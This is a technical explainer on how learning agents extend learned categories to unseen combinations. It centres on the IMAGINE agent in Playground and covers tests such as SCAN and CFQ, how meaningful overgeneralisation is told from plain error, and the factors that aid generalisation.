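# How Learning Agents Extend Learned Categories to Unseen Combinations, and How Meaningful Overgeneralisation Is Told from Error

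## What does it mean for an agent to extend a category to an unseen combination?

A learning agent is a system that acts in an environment and changes its behaviour through experience. For example, an agent might steer a hand around a flat, simulated world of animals, plants and furniture. It has already made a red lion grow by carrying food to it. It then gets the goal "grow tree", which it has never practised, and after that "grow lamp". Carrying food to the tree does nothing, because trees in this world grow only with water. The lamp stays the same size whatever the agent brings.

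Compositional generalisation is the correct handling of unseen combinations of familiar parts, as in the case of the tree. It matters because nobody can train a machine on every pairing of action and object, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists it as the open challenge for agents that are given their goals in words. The mistakes are informative too. Carrying water to a lamp is a fairly sensible mistake after water has made lions grow, whereas driving the hand into a corner is a mistake with no sensible reason behind it.

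The lion, the tree and the lamp come from Playground, a world that Colas, Karch and colleagues built for an agent called IMAGINE and described in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020). Its 32 object types are ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture and two supplies (food and water). Each scene contains three objects, each of which is red, blue or green. The agent's goals are short phrases built on the action words *go*, *grasp* and *grow*.

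The agent learns a policy and a separate reward function. The policy, which controls the hand, maps the agent's observations and current goal to actions. The reward function takes a scene and a goal and returns 1 if the scene satisfies the goal and 0 if it does not. Programmers often write reward functions by hand, but this agent has to learn its own from sentences such as "you grasp red door", which a simulated caregiver supplies after each attempt. A category can therefore extend to a new combination in one of these models but not the other. For example, the reward function may correctly recognise a grown tree when the policy cannot reliably produce one.

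### Parts and combinations

A category is a set of object types that share a name or a behaviour, such as living things. A predicate is the action word of a goal. In Playground, the numbers that describe an object give its type, position, colour, size and whether the hand is holding it, but do not mark it as an animal or a plant. The agent encounters "animal" only as a word in some of the descriptions, and has to connect it to lions and flies but not to sofas.

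The usual vocabulary comes from *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019), which studied systems that turn questions into database queries. It calls the primitive elements atoms and the ways of putting them together compounds. For example, a system trained on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" might be tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which combines familiar atoms into a new compound. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) expresses the same idea in terms of sets. A combination is a pair (p, r), where p lists the parts and r is the rule that joins them, and the training and test sets share no combinations (C_train ∩ C_test = ∅). In "grow red tree", the parts are the three words and the rule is the order predicate, colour, object.

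Newness also comes in degrees, which Keysers and colleagues measure by comparing how often each item occurs in training (p) and in the test (q). They use the Chernoff coefficient, C_α = Σ p^α q^(1−α), which equals 1 when the two distributions match and 0 when they do not overlap. The divergence is 1 − C_α. They set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. An item ten times rarer in training than in the test contributes about 32% of what a perfect match would at α = 0.5, and about 79% at α = 0.1. An item absent from training contributes nothing at either setting. The compound measure therefore depends mostly on whether a combination occurred in training at all, and little on how often. On this view, a good test has almost no atom divergence and as much compound divergence as possible.

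Colas and colleagues chose their test goals on this principle. Of the 256 goals that an agent can achieve in Playground they held out 64, which means that the caregiver never describes them. A few cells of the resulting grid:

| | lion | fly | tree | lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grasp | trained | held out | trained, except "red tree" | trained |
| grow | trained (food or water works) | trained (food or water works) | held out (only water works) | impossible |

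The two cells at the bottom right look very similar to the agent. It has grasped both trees and lamps, so it can tell what both words refer to. It has grown animals, so it has encountered growing, but it has never heard of a tree or a lamp growing. Almost the only hint that separates the two cases is that the training descriptions of grasping apply "living thing" to lions and trees but never to lamps.

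Eight of the 64 held-out goals contain the word "flower", which the agent never hears in training. They do not belong in such a grid because they test an unknown word rather than a new combination of known words.

### Four kinds of new combination

IMAGINE also makes up goals of its own by swapping words between phrases it has heard, and this yields 136 new phrases. They differ in what Playground allows:

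- Feasible, and working as before (12 phrases). "Grasp any fly" takes the same approach and the same closing of the gripper as grasping a lion. If the agent simply does what it did before, it succeeds.
- Feasible, with changed dynamics (44 phrases, nearly all about plants). "Grow any tree" is the example. Before they had practised on plants, the agents brought them food and water about equally often, as they would for an animal, so the old behaviour worked about half the time at best.
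- Well-formed but impossible (68 phrases). "Grow any lamp" is a perfectly good phrase and a person knows what it would mean for it to come true, but no sequence of actions brings it about. Goals like this are infeasible goals. Most of them ask for furniture or supplies to grow.
- Ill-formed (12 phrases). "Grow blue red thing" puts a second colour where the noun modifier "any" or nothing should stand, and describes no object in the world.

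Whether a phrase counts as impossible or ill-formed depends partly on the grammar researchers choose, although the choice matters little for lamps. Colas and colleagues classify "go bottom top" as syntactically incorrect and "go left bottom" as correct but unachievable. Most people would take "go left bottom" to mean the bottom-left corner, which exists, but the grammar's name for that zone is "bottom left".

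### Unseen, improbable and impossible

A combination is unseen if it is absent from the agent's training record, improbable if it rarely happens, and impossible if the environment does not allow it. It can be unseen without being improbable or impossible. Growing a tree, for example, is unseen for the agent, but the environment allows it, and it is not improbable once the water arrives.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, show how people distinguish some of these. Baking a cake inside an oven is probable, inside an airfryer improbable, inside a freezer impossible, and inside a sigh inconceivable (labelled "nonsense" in the response key). The study's 149 participants sorted short descriptions like these very consistently. But in a second experiment, which used likelihood ratings from 0 to 100, impossible and inconceivable events were both rated near zero, and the ratings did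 not separate them. So people do not seem to tell these categories apart simply by using a single scale of felt likelihood. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the difference is one of kind or of degree. The distinction between improbable and impossible also takes time to develop, since earlier studies that they review found that young children tend to call improbable events impossible.

An agent that judged phrases only by how often it had heard them would do worse than those children, because "grow tree" and "grow lamp" both have a count of zero.

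Whether an instruction is impossible can also depend on the scene. For *MAGELLAN*, a later project from the same research group, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) built Little-Zoo, a text version of Playground in which each goal combines an instruction with a starting scene. Growing a lion can be impossible in one scene only because the water is missing, and possible in another.

Researchers who want a clean measure of correct generalisation usually leave infeasible goals out of the test. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, require that a new pairing be plausible given the rest of the data. Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, tested a robot on only five of the nine available undemonstrated pairings of object and target, leaving out those where feasibility or difficulty could confound the result. This is the right choice for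 measuring correct generalisation, but it also excludes the lamp, the case where a sensible wrong answer is easiest to see.

### Overgeneralisation and plain error

Overgeneralisation means applying a learned rule to a case where it does not hold. The textbook example is a child who says "goed" for "went".

A meaningful overgeneralisation follows from a rule that the agent's training supported. The central example is an agent that carries water to a lamp after water has made animals grow. Colas and colleagues call attempts to grow a door "a meaningful form of generalization" for an agent that does not yet know that doors never grow. This differs from a child saying "goed", because the child has probably heard "went" many times and so already has evidence against the error. The agent has no such evidence when it first tries to grow a lamp.

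The requirement of support rules out some overgeneralisations. Suppose an agent tried to grow red lamps but not blue ones. This would suggest it had learned that only red things grow, which its training contradicts, because blue lions grew too. The agent would be overgeneralising from a rule that its experience gave it no reason to accept.

A plain error is a failure that no learned rule explains. For example, the agent moves its hand at random, or it reaches the water but lacks the skill to grip it.

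A success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent achieves the goal, does not show why an agent fails. On "grow lamp", an agent that waters the lamp and an agent that spins in a corner both score zero. Higher scores can be ambiguous too. On "grow tree", an agent that always delivers a supply but picks food or water at random scores 50%, as does an agent that always picks water but drops it half the time. The first agent needs to learn that plants need water, while the second needs to learn to carry the water without dropping it.

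Success rates in real tests also fail to distinguish between kinds of failure. Yang and colleagues evaluated vision-language-action models, which map camera images and a written instruction to robot movements, on their five new pairings of object and target in simulation, such as "put the wine bottle on the stove". Two of the models, π0 and GR00T N1.7, had nearly identical success rates of 2.9% and 2.0%. Yang and colleagues also recorded what the robot did in each failed attempt. π0 completed a trained task that shared the instruction's target in 48.8% of its attempts, and one that shared its object in 9.6%. For GR00T the figures were 25.5% and 39.3%. The robot completed none of the tasks in 38.1% of attempts for π0 and 31.3% for GR00T, and in several of these that the researchers inspected by hand, it had failed at an earlier step, such as grasping the object. Completing the wrong trained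 task is a different failure from failing to grasp the object, though it doesn't prove that the model follows a rule, since it could be habit.

### Why training data always leaves several extensions open

The training record never settles which rule an agent ought to have learned. "Supplies make animals grow", "supplies make living things grow" and "supplies make everything grow" all fit an agent's experience with lions and flies, but they differ on whether a tree or a lamp can grow. Playground's training descriptions leave open whether 22 of the 32 object types can grow (the plants, the furniture and the supplies). Answering yes or no for each gives 2^22 possible rules, over four million, and all of them fit the training data. The data alone does not rank them, even though most are rules that nobody would bother to write down.

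Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026), in *Relational Structural Causal Models*, prove a stronger result. For any model of how a world works, and any set of object arrangements seen so far, another model gives the same probabilities for all of those arrangements and different ones for a new arrangement. In their traffic example, one model has a car brake if any signal that controls it shows "walk" to pedestrians, or if someone is crossing in its path, with a 20% chance that the driver does the opposite. The other model is the same except that the signals count only if an *odd* number of them show "walk". The two models give the same probabilities when each car is controlled by at most one signal, so more data from such streets would not tell them apart. But if a car is controlled by two signals, both showing "walk", and nobody is crossing, it brakes with probability 0.8 in the first model and 0.2 in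 the second.

A learner chooses between rules that fit its data equally well using something it brings to the data, such as a preference for simple rules, a design that treats all objects alike, or a readiness to treat things with a shared name in the same way. The definition of a meaningful overgeneralisation has to take this into account. "Water makes everything grow except lamps" fits the lion's history exactly as well as "water makes everything grow", so a rule should count as supported by training only if a learner with some stated preference would pick it from among the rules that fit. Anyone who calls a failed attempt meaningful should be able to name the rule and the preference, preferably before watching the attempt, because an observer with enough ingenuity can find a rule to fit almost any behaviour, including spinning in a corner.

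## How can an agent learn what counts as a living thing and apply it to goals it was never shown?

IMAGINE's input has 32 entries for an object's type, one for each type, and only the entry for the object's own type is on. In these entries, a cactus is as similar to a sofa as it is to a rose. The agent can therefore learn about living things as a group only from the words of the simulated caregiver, which Colas and colleagues call the social partner, and from what happens when the agent moves objects around.

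### The world and the partner

Playground is a flat square, and the hand starts each attempt in the middle. At every step the agent chooses three numbers, two to move the hand and one to open or close the gripper. To make an animal or a plant grow, the agent has to grasp the right supply and carry it to that animal or plant. Objects start at random sizes, so the agent can't tell from a lion's current size alone whether it has grown. The agent's input therefore also includes the change in every feature since the attempt began.

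The social partner is a short program. Before an attempt, it sets up the scene with the things the goal requires. For "grow red cat", it places a red cat and a supply, and fills the remaining place at random. After the attempt, it gives every true description of the final scene except the held-out ones. The agent turns each description into a goal by dropping the word "you".

The agent also learns from what the partner leaves out. If the partner does not mention a goal the agent already knows, the agent records that goal as not achieved. For example, after grasping a lamp, it stores "grasp any lamp" as a positive example and "grasp any living thing" as a negative one. Without negative examples, the agent could take "living thing" to mean any object.

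### From a phrase to a judgement

The language encoder is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a phrase word by word and turns it into a list of 100 numbers called the goal embedding. The encoder starts with random weights and learns alongside the reward function from the same examples. It therefore learns to represent words in ways that help predict whether a scene satisfies a phrase.

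The reward function takes the scene and the goal embedding and works through the objects one at a time:

R(s, g) = NN_OR( [ NN_R( s_obj(i) ⊙ α_g ) ] for i = 1, …, N )

- s is the scene and g is the goal embedding.
- N is the number of objects in the scene, which is three, and i picks out one of them.
- s_obj(i) is the part of the scene that concerns object i: its features, the state of the hand, and the changes in both since the start.
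- α_g is the attention vector. It has one number between 0 and 1 for each entry of s_obj(i), and a one-layer network computes it from g.
- ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so an entry with attention near 0 vanishes and an entry with attention near 1 passes through.
- NN_R is a small neural network that outputs the probability that object i satisfies the goal. The same network judges every object.
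- NN_OR is a network that returns 1 if at least one of these probabilities is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

When Colas and colleagues plotted the attention vectors of one trained agent, they found that the vectors for "grow" goals kept the change in an object's size. The treatment of object types was reversed, with the vector suppressing the entry for the type named in the goal and keeping the others. If the goal is "grow any dog" and the scene contains a dog, some water and a sofa, every type entry for the dog is close to zero, while one entry for the sofa stays active. NN_R only has to learn that an object counts if no type entry is active and its size has increased.

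Judging each object with the same network leaves the agent with much less to learn, because what the network learns about a dog in the first position also applies to a dog in the third. Colas and his co-authors compared this modular design with a flat one that reads the whole scene as a single list. They trained both on 50,000 recorded attempts and scored them by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls if a classifier misses achieved goals or reports goals that were not achieved. The modular reward function scored 0.98 on training goals and 0.64 on held-out goals, though its held-out scores varied widely (standard deviation 0.22). The flat one scored 0.60 on training goals and 0.22 on held-out goals.

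The recorded attempts had to come from an agent that was already learning to act. Random movements hardly ever make anything grow, so a reward function trained on them had too few positive examples. In the full system, the policy and the reward function improve together, since a better policy produces more examples of growth to train the reward function.

### Carrying "living thing" from grasping to growing

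The training goals include "grasp any living thing" and "grow any animal", but not "grow any living thing". The agent can still infer what the missing goal means from what it learned about the other two.

The agent learns which objects count as living things from grasping. To predict when the partner will say "you grasp any living thing", its reward function has to treat 20 of the 32 type entries alike. The agent learns the verb "grow" from growing animals, since phrases with "grow" become true when an object of the right type gets bigger.

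For "grow any living thing", the encoder must produce an embedding that brings out both patterns at once, so that the attention vector suppresses the 20 living types and lets the change in size through. If it does, the reward function will recognise a grown cactus, even though plants have never appeared in a description of growing.

Nothing in the design guarantees this, because the encoder could turn the new phrase into numbers that have little to do with those for either of the old phrases. When Colas and colleagues projected the goal embeddings onto two dimensions, the embeddings clustered mainly by predicate and then by colour, with little visible grouping by object type or category. But a two-dimensional projection can hide structure, and the attention vector for "grasp any living thing" singled out the living types.

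Training phrases such as "Grow any red thing" may give the agent more help than intended. This phrase is not among the held-out goals, and it is true when a red cactus grows. Since the partner gives every training description that applies, the agent could be told that something grew when only a cactus did. That would make the reward function's ability to recognise growing plants slightly less impressive. Training an agent without the three phrases of this form would show how much they contribute.

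### Acting on a goal

The policy is also built object by object:

Π(s, g) = NN_action( Σ NN_Π( s_obj(i) ⊙ β_g ) )

β_g is the policy's own attention vector, NN_Π processes each object separately, and NN_action turns the sum of the results into the three numbers that control the hand. The policy adds up the results, where the reward function asks if any one object qualifies, because an action can depend on several objects at once. To grow a lion, the hand has to take account of where the water is as well as where the lion is.

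The policy learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and shifting towards those that lead to reward. All of its rewards come from the learned reward function, which is still poor early on. Even so, the policy learned about as well as one that had a fully trained reward function from the beginning.

The agent also reuses old experience through a method called hindsight replay. If it tried to grasp a sofa and grasped a door instead, it can replay that attempt as if the door had been the goal. For each stored step, the reward function checks 40 candidate goals for one that the scene satisfies. The candidates can include invented goals, so an agent that happens to water a cactus while pursuing something else can count this as practice for "grow any cactus".

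### Inventing goals by swapping words

If two known phrases differ in exactly one word, the agent treats the two differing words as interchangeable. For example, if it knows "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it can swap "grasp" for "grow" in "grasp green tree" to produce "grow green tree". The method uses only the words themselves, without access to what the phrases mean or what has happened in the world.

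The 136 new phrases, counted from Colas and colleagues' list without its two duplicate entries, come from swaps like these:

| Kind of phrase | Number | Example | A swap that produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievable | 56 | grow green tree | "grow" for "grasp" in "grasp green tree" |
| Growing furniture or supplies | 56 | grow any lamp | "grow" for "grasp" in "grasp any lamp" |
| Impossible movements | 12 | go center left | "center" for "bottom" in "go bottom left" |
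| Ill-formed | 12 | grow blue red thing | "blue" for "any" in "grow any red thing" |

Of the 136 phrases, 56 (41%) are achievable. The final paper gives 45%, although an earlier version gives 41.2%. The higher figure may exclude the ill-formed phrases, since 56 is 45% of the remaining 124.

The same swap produces both the possible "grow green tree" and the impossible "grow any lamp". Once the agent starts inventing goals, it draws half of its targets from those it has invented and half from those it has heard. It therefore spends much of its practice on impossible goals.

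### Five types of generalisation

The 64 held-out goals fall into five groups. The last column of the table shows how the policy handled them before any practice on invented goals.

| What is new | Held-out goals | Number | Policy without practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colour with an object | blue door, red tree and green dog, in any goal | 4 | succeeds |
| A word | every goal with "flower" | 8 | fails |
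| A predicate with a category | grasp any animal, or one of a given colour | 4 | succeeds |
| A predicate with an object | grasp any fly, or one of a given colour | 4 | succeeds |
| A predicate whose workings change | grow any plant type, "plant" or "living thing", with or without a colour | 44 | succeeds in part |

For "grasp red tree", the agent must combine what it knows about red objects and trees of other colours. "Grasp any animal" is harder to put together because the agent has encountered the word "animal" only in phrases about growing, so it must combine the category learned from those phrases with the action learned from grasping other things. Grasping the fly requires a similar combination, but with a single object instead of a category. In all three groups, the hand movements that worked in training still work.

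The flower goals fail because the encoder has never processed the word "flower", and the unfamiliar word disrupts how it encodes the rest of the phrase. When told to grasp "any flower", the agent does not work out by elimination, as a person might, that the flower must be the one object in the scene whose name it has never encountered. It often fails even with "grasp red flower", where going for the red object would usually be enough.

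An agent could also succeed on a phrase like "grasp red tree" by luck. With only three objects in a scene, an agent that used only the word "red" would often pick the right one. Colas and colleagues checked for this on the training goals by adding distractors, such as a red cat and a green tree next to a red tree. The success rate was 98.1% in these scenes and 97.5% in ordinary ones, not a significant difference. So the agent does use all the words, at least in phrases it has practised.

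Across all held-out goals, agents with the modular policy succeeded 76% of the time if they invented goals and 51% if they did not. Agents with the flat policy succeeded 15% of the time with invented goals and 17% without. Inventing goals evidently helps only if the policy can make use of them. But the flat policy also reached only 40% on its training goals, against 95% for the modular one. Its low score on new goals is therefore partly due to poor learning of the training goals, so comparing the two policies does not measure generalisation alone.

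The gain from 51% to 76% comes almost entirely from plants, which account for 44 of the 64 goals. If the modular agents always succeeded on the twelve goals about colours, animals and flies and never on the eight about flowers, these averages would imply a success rate on plant goals of about 47% without invented goals and 83% with them. These are rough estimates, but they fit Colas and his co-authors' observation that practice made much difference only on plant goals.

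### Why the agent brings food to a plant

In its first attempts at plants, the agent uses food and water equally often because its experience with animals gave it no reason to favour either. Colas and colleagues measured this split in scenes where both were available. A video on their project page shows an agent carrying food to a plant, without effect.

The reward function can extend "grow" to plants correctly while the policy extends it too far. To recognise growth, the reward function has to check whether an object of the right type has become bigger, which is the same test for a cactus as for a lion. The policy has to make the object grow, and food works for the lion but does nothing for the cactus.

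This gap lets the agent correct itself. If it carries food to the cactus, the cactus stays the same size and the reward function returns 0. If it carries water, the cactus grows and the reward function returns 1. Over many attempts, the policy shifts towards water, which Colas and his co-authors call behavioural adaptation. The partner never comments on these goals because it has no descriptions for them, so the agent relies on its own reward function to judge success. One reviewer of Colas and colleagues' paper likewise explained the benefit of invented goals by saying that it is easier to learn a reward function that generalises than a policy that does.

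The correction also transfers from one plant to another. In a variant where the agents could invent only half of the achievable goals, they did about as well on plant goals they had never invented as on those they had practised. This suggests they learned something about plants in general and did not have to discover separately that roses and bushes need water.

The evidence for the shift depends on which scenes the researchers used, because the partner can leave the agent with only one kind of supply to choose. The partner adds food or water when the goal is to grow an animal, but always adds water when the goal is to grow a plant. The scene then holds the plant, the water and one random object. If the partner draws that object evenly from the 32 types, it will be food in only about one scene in 32. In the other scenes water is the only supply, so an agent that brings the plant whatever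 supply it finds will bring water.

According to the paper's supplement, an agent without practice cannot succeed on plant goals more than half the time, since it will choose food in the other half. That limit holds only if both supplies are in the scene. If the success rates come from the partner's usual scenes, where food is rare, a rate near 50% must have some other cause, such as a policy that often fails to fetch any supply when the goal names a plant. The record of which supply the agent carried in scenes that contained both is better evidence that it was treating plants like animals.

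It is also less clear what the agent has learned by the end. During practice on plant goals, almost every scene contains water and hardly any contains food. The agent could come to prefer water because all its rewards followed water and it had very few failed attempts with food to learn from. Replayed attempts at other goals may supply some of these failures, since an agent growing a lion with food may have had a plant in the same scene. Still, the agent could prefer water without having learned that food does not make plants grow. Putting food in half of the practice scenes, and leaving water out of some of them, would distinguish these two possibilities.

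### What the reviewers doubted

Several of the four reviewers who assessed Colas and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS 2020, a machine learning conference, thought that 256 achievable goals was a small number and that Playground was a simple world. The researchers answered that the goals cover moving, grasping and growing, while agents in earlier work often only walked up to an object. They added that a small world let them control the conditions closely. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it does not show that the method would work in a larger world.

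One reviewer wanted IMAGINE tested in BabyAI, an existing grid world for agents that follow instructions. Another suspected that the architecture was too specific to Playground and would need a new grammar for every setting. The researchers replied that existing test worlds lacked two things they needed: a partner that describes outcomes instead of giving orders, and categories of objects that behave differently. They also suggested that word patterns from one setting could carry over to another, and that a program could translate more natural language into simpler phrases, but they offered no experiment on either suggestion. The reviewer who asked about BabyAI still recommended acceptance.

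Another objection was that it is unclear when a person would be willing to describe everything an agent has done but not to say whether it had reached its goal. The researchers pointed to children, who mostly pursue their own goals while adults comment on what they do, and to their own project on digital assistants in smart homes. Descriptions also have the practical advantage that one comment can teach the agent about a goal it was not pursuing at the time.

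The partner's abilities are also a strong assumption. A real caregiver is sometimes out of the room and never mentions everything that is true of a scene. Colas and colleagues tested both limitations by having the partner attend only some of the attempts, down to one in twenty, and, in other runs, give just one positive and one negative description at a time. They report that the agents cope with both. They did not test a partner that makes mistakes, and a reviewer asked why. False descriptions could do more harm than missing ones, because they would train the reward function that the agent later uses to judge its own practice.

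A reviewer also questioned the paper's description of the new goals as "out-of-distribution". Any phrase the agent has not met is trivially outside its past experience, but a new combination of familiar words would be quite ordinary under a good model of language. In reply, the researchers used Keysers and colleagues' measures to claim that the held-out goals have no atom divergence and as much compound divergence as possible. The claim of no atom divergence is not quite right, because "flower" is a new atom and the familiar words occur at different rates in the two sets. For example, "grow" appears in 49 of the 64 held-out goals but in only about a quarter of the training goals.

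One reviewer asked what happens when an invented goal is impossible. The written reply did not address this, but the partner's rules for arranging scenes partly answer it. The partner places the object named in the goal and, for any goal that begins with "grow", adds a supply, so an agent trying to grow a lamp will normally have both a lamp and something to carry to it. In the earlier version of the paper, agents with goals of this kind brought food or water to the furniture in 35% of attempts. Working out how much of this behaviour comes from the goal would also require knowing how often the same agents carry supplies to a lamp when pursuing a different goal.

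## Under what conditions do agents handle unseen combinations correctly?

IMAGINE consists of neural networks, and researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether such networks can handle new combinations except by luck. In 1988, the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". They called this property of thought systematicity, and explained it by saying that the mind applies rules with slots, such as "X loves Y", which work the same way for every name that fits. A neural network has no such rules built in, so depending on its training, it may learn both sentences or only one. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks do not explain why human thought is systematic.

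Connectionists, the defenders of neural networks, disagreed about which part of this argument to reject. Paul Smolensky accepted that thought has structure and showed in 1990 how a network could represent it, by binding each word to its role within a single pattern of activity. Others doubted that people are as systematic as the argument requires. Language offers some support for this doubt. Baroni (2019) points out in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* that speakers also extend some patterns by resemblance, for example when they inflect irregular verbs.

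Experiments on trained networks can show whether a particular network's outputs for new combinations match those a rule would produce, but they cannot settle this dispute, because Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could learn to give the right answers. The best-known test is SCAN, a miniature language that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018. Its commands translate into sequences of actions, so "jump twice and run" becomes JUMP JUMP RUN.

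When the researchers held out a random fifth of the commands, recurrent networks got practically all of them right. When the networks were instead trained on "jump" alone and every command without "jump", their accuracy on commands like "jump twice" was 12.5%. This test is a little unfair, since a learner could reasonably conclude that "jump" does not combine with anything. A later version therefore held out only the pairing of "around" with "right" and included plenty of training evidence that "left" and "right" work alike, but accuracy fell to 2.5%.

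A convolutional network, which processes the words of a command in parallel, did much better on the same two tests, with 69.2% and 56.7%. But Baroni reports that its errors followed no pattern. For example, it could carry out "run around right" but not "walk around right". A network that had learned what "around right" means should manage both or neither, so these scores are poor evidence that the network learned a rule.

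Better training has since overcome some of the early failures. Wold, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Generalization with Grounded Language Models*, credit this progress to Lake and Baroni's later work on meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems to become better at learning. In Wold and colleagues' own experiments, however, language models connected to a database of facts still struggled with new combinations of familiar relations.

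### How to build a fair test

SCAN leaves hand-picked combinations out of its training data. Keysers and colleagues wanted a method that would work for any dataset whose examples come from known rules. Their method aims to keep the frequencies of individual elements similar in the training and test sets (low atom divergence), so that unfamiliar words cannot explain a failure, while making the frequencies of their combinations differ (high compound divergence).

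Their divergence measure runs from 0 (same distribution) to 1 (no overlap) and can be calculated by hand for a toy language with two verbs and two nouns. In this example, half the test phrases are "grasp lion" and half are "grow tree", and only whole phrases count as compounds.

| Training phrases | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|
| All four phrases equally often | 0 | 0.07 |
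| 45% "grasp tree", 45% "grow lion", 5% each of the test phrases | 0 | 0.21 |
| 50% "grasp tree", 50% "grow lion" | 0 | 1 |

The atom divergence is always 0 because each verb makes up half of the verbs, and each noun half of the nouns, in both training and test. In the middle row, each test phrase has a frequency of 0.05 in training and 0.5 in the test, so it adds 0.05^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 ≈ 0.40 to the Chernoff coefficient. The two phrases together add 0.79, so the compound divergence is 1 − 0.79 = 0.21. By this measure, the split loses most of its difficulty if the test phrases make up even a tenth of the training data.

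For a real dataset, a program adds examples one at a time to the training or the test set, choosing each to keep both divergences close to their targets. It can also remove examples if it gets stuck. On CFQ, the researchers' own set of about 240,000 questions, the program produced a split with a compound divergence of about 0.7 and an atom divergence of at most 0.02.

Three standard architectures answered 97% to 99% of CFQ questions correctly after a random split, but only 15% to 19% after a split with maximum compound divergence. On SCAN, the same change reduced their accuracy from nearly 100% to between 1% and 6%. Accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose (R² between 0.81 and 0.88), while differences in the length of questions and answers predicted accuracy poorly (R² between 0.11 and 0.22). According to *-CFQ* (2020), accuracy also fell with divergence in architectures designed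 specifically for compositional generalisation.

### What the environment contributes

Agents that move around and handle objects have sometimes done much better than these text-to-text networks, with no special mechanism for combining words. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, gave an agent ordinary networks for images, words and memory, and trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulated 3D room. The agent learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When told to lift the others, it succeeded almost every time. In a harder version, it learned to lift all the small objects and to put some of them on a bed or a tray. It then put the others where it was told in over 90% of attempts.

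Hill and his co-authors changed one feature of the training at a time to find out why.

| Feature | Task | Success on held-out pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Training objects: 6, 40 or 100 | find something that is *not* the named object | 40%, 60%, 78% |
| View: whole grid from above, grid centred on the agent, or 3D room in first person | put an object on the bed | 40%, 60%, 63% |
| World: 2D grid or 3D room | find an object by colour and shape | 91%, 97% |
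| Input: one still image or a moving agent's view | pick out an object by colour and shape | 80%, 100% |

The number of training objects had the largest effect. The room held two objects, so guessing would give 50% on the "not" task. With only six training objects, the agent scored below 50%, which means it usually went to the object it was supposed to avoid. The researchers suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a name for the other five training objects. This works in training when there are only five objects to remember. With a hundred, learning what "not" means becomes easier than memorising the objects, although at 78% the agent was still not applying it reliably.

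Hill and colleagues compared views to find out why agents generalise better in 3D worlds. Centring the grid on the agent accounted for most of the gap, even though it made the training task harder. In a centred view, an object directly ahead looks the same wherever the agent stands, so what the agent learns in one corner also applies in the others. Merely hiding part of the grid did not bring the same benefit.

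A moving agent also sees each object from many angles and distances, which works like extra training data. The still-image model and the agent had the same training instructions and almost the same architecture, and the difference in test scores was large and statistically significant. Part of this difference may arise because the still-image model learned less well in general, since it reached only 95% on its training instructions. The six-point difference between the grid and the 3D room on colours and shapes was not significant, with just five agents in each condition.

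The results on putting also suggest that variety in training matters. In the comparison of views, the agents practised putting with only three objects, and their success rate in the 3D room was 63%. In the earlier experiment, which used a larger set of objects, the rate was over 90%. The two tasks differed in other ways, but having fewer examples of the verb seems the most likely reason for the drop.

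### How many combinations must be seen

An agent can't meet every combination, so it matters how few it needs to see to handle the rest. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) studied this with image classifiers in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They took two properties, such as colour and shape, with n possible values each, and trained the network on k combinations for each value. With n = 10 and k = 2, for example, the network sees 20 of the 100 combinations and has to recognise colour and shape in the other 80.

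They found that extra images of the same combinations did not help. What helped was more values and more combinations. With little variety, the networks relied on accidental features. With a moderate amount they learned features that told the values apart but did not combine neatly. Only with a lot of variety did they represent a red square as the sum of one vector for red and another for square:

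u(red, square) = u(red) + u(square)

Uselis and his co-authors prove that two combinations per value are enough for perfect generalisation once the representation has this form. Simple arithmetic shows why so few can go so far. If a network knows the vectors for a red square, a red circle and a blue circle, then

u(blue, square) = u(blue, circle) + u(red, square) − u(red, circle)

This works only if the known combinations overlap. If red and blue objects never shared a shape, the agent would have no pair differing only in colour, so it could not isolate the effect of colour by subtraction.

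However, a network needs far more than two combinations per value to learn the additive form in the first place. The researchers also made the test easier than usual, for example by selecting the version of each network with the best test score. Pretrained vision models such as CLIP, which learn from huge collections of captioned images, scored above chance but well short of perfect. Despite their size, these collections contain few or no examples of many plausible pairings, such as "melted apple".

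### What larger models change

The evidence on model size is mixed. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Linlu Qiu and others in which larger language models did no better than smaller ones after fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse. Performance improved with size when the models were instead given a few examples in the prompt, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them.

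Scores on the maximum-divergence splits of CFQ have risen sharply since 2019, when the best architecture reached 19%. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* reports that, in experiments from 2026, Llama and Qwen models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged 81% and 79% after ordinary fine-tuning. The early failures were therefore not due to a fixed limit of neural networks.

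It is harder to say how much of the improvement is compositional generalisation. Models are pretrained on vast amounts of text, and CFQ has been public for years, so a combination missing from the fine-tuning data may not be new to the model. Results on SCAN, a toy language that a person could learn in minutes, are another reason for caution. The same two models scored 69% and 78% on a split built around the phrase "turn left", and only 12% and 18% when the test commands required longer action sequences than any in training.

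### What additive learners cannot do

A sum is convenient for colours and shapes because red means the same thing on a square as on a circle. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) worked out what happens when a learner can use only sums on new combinations.

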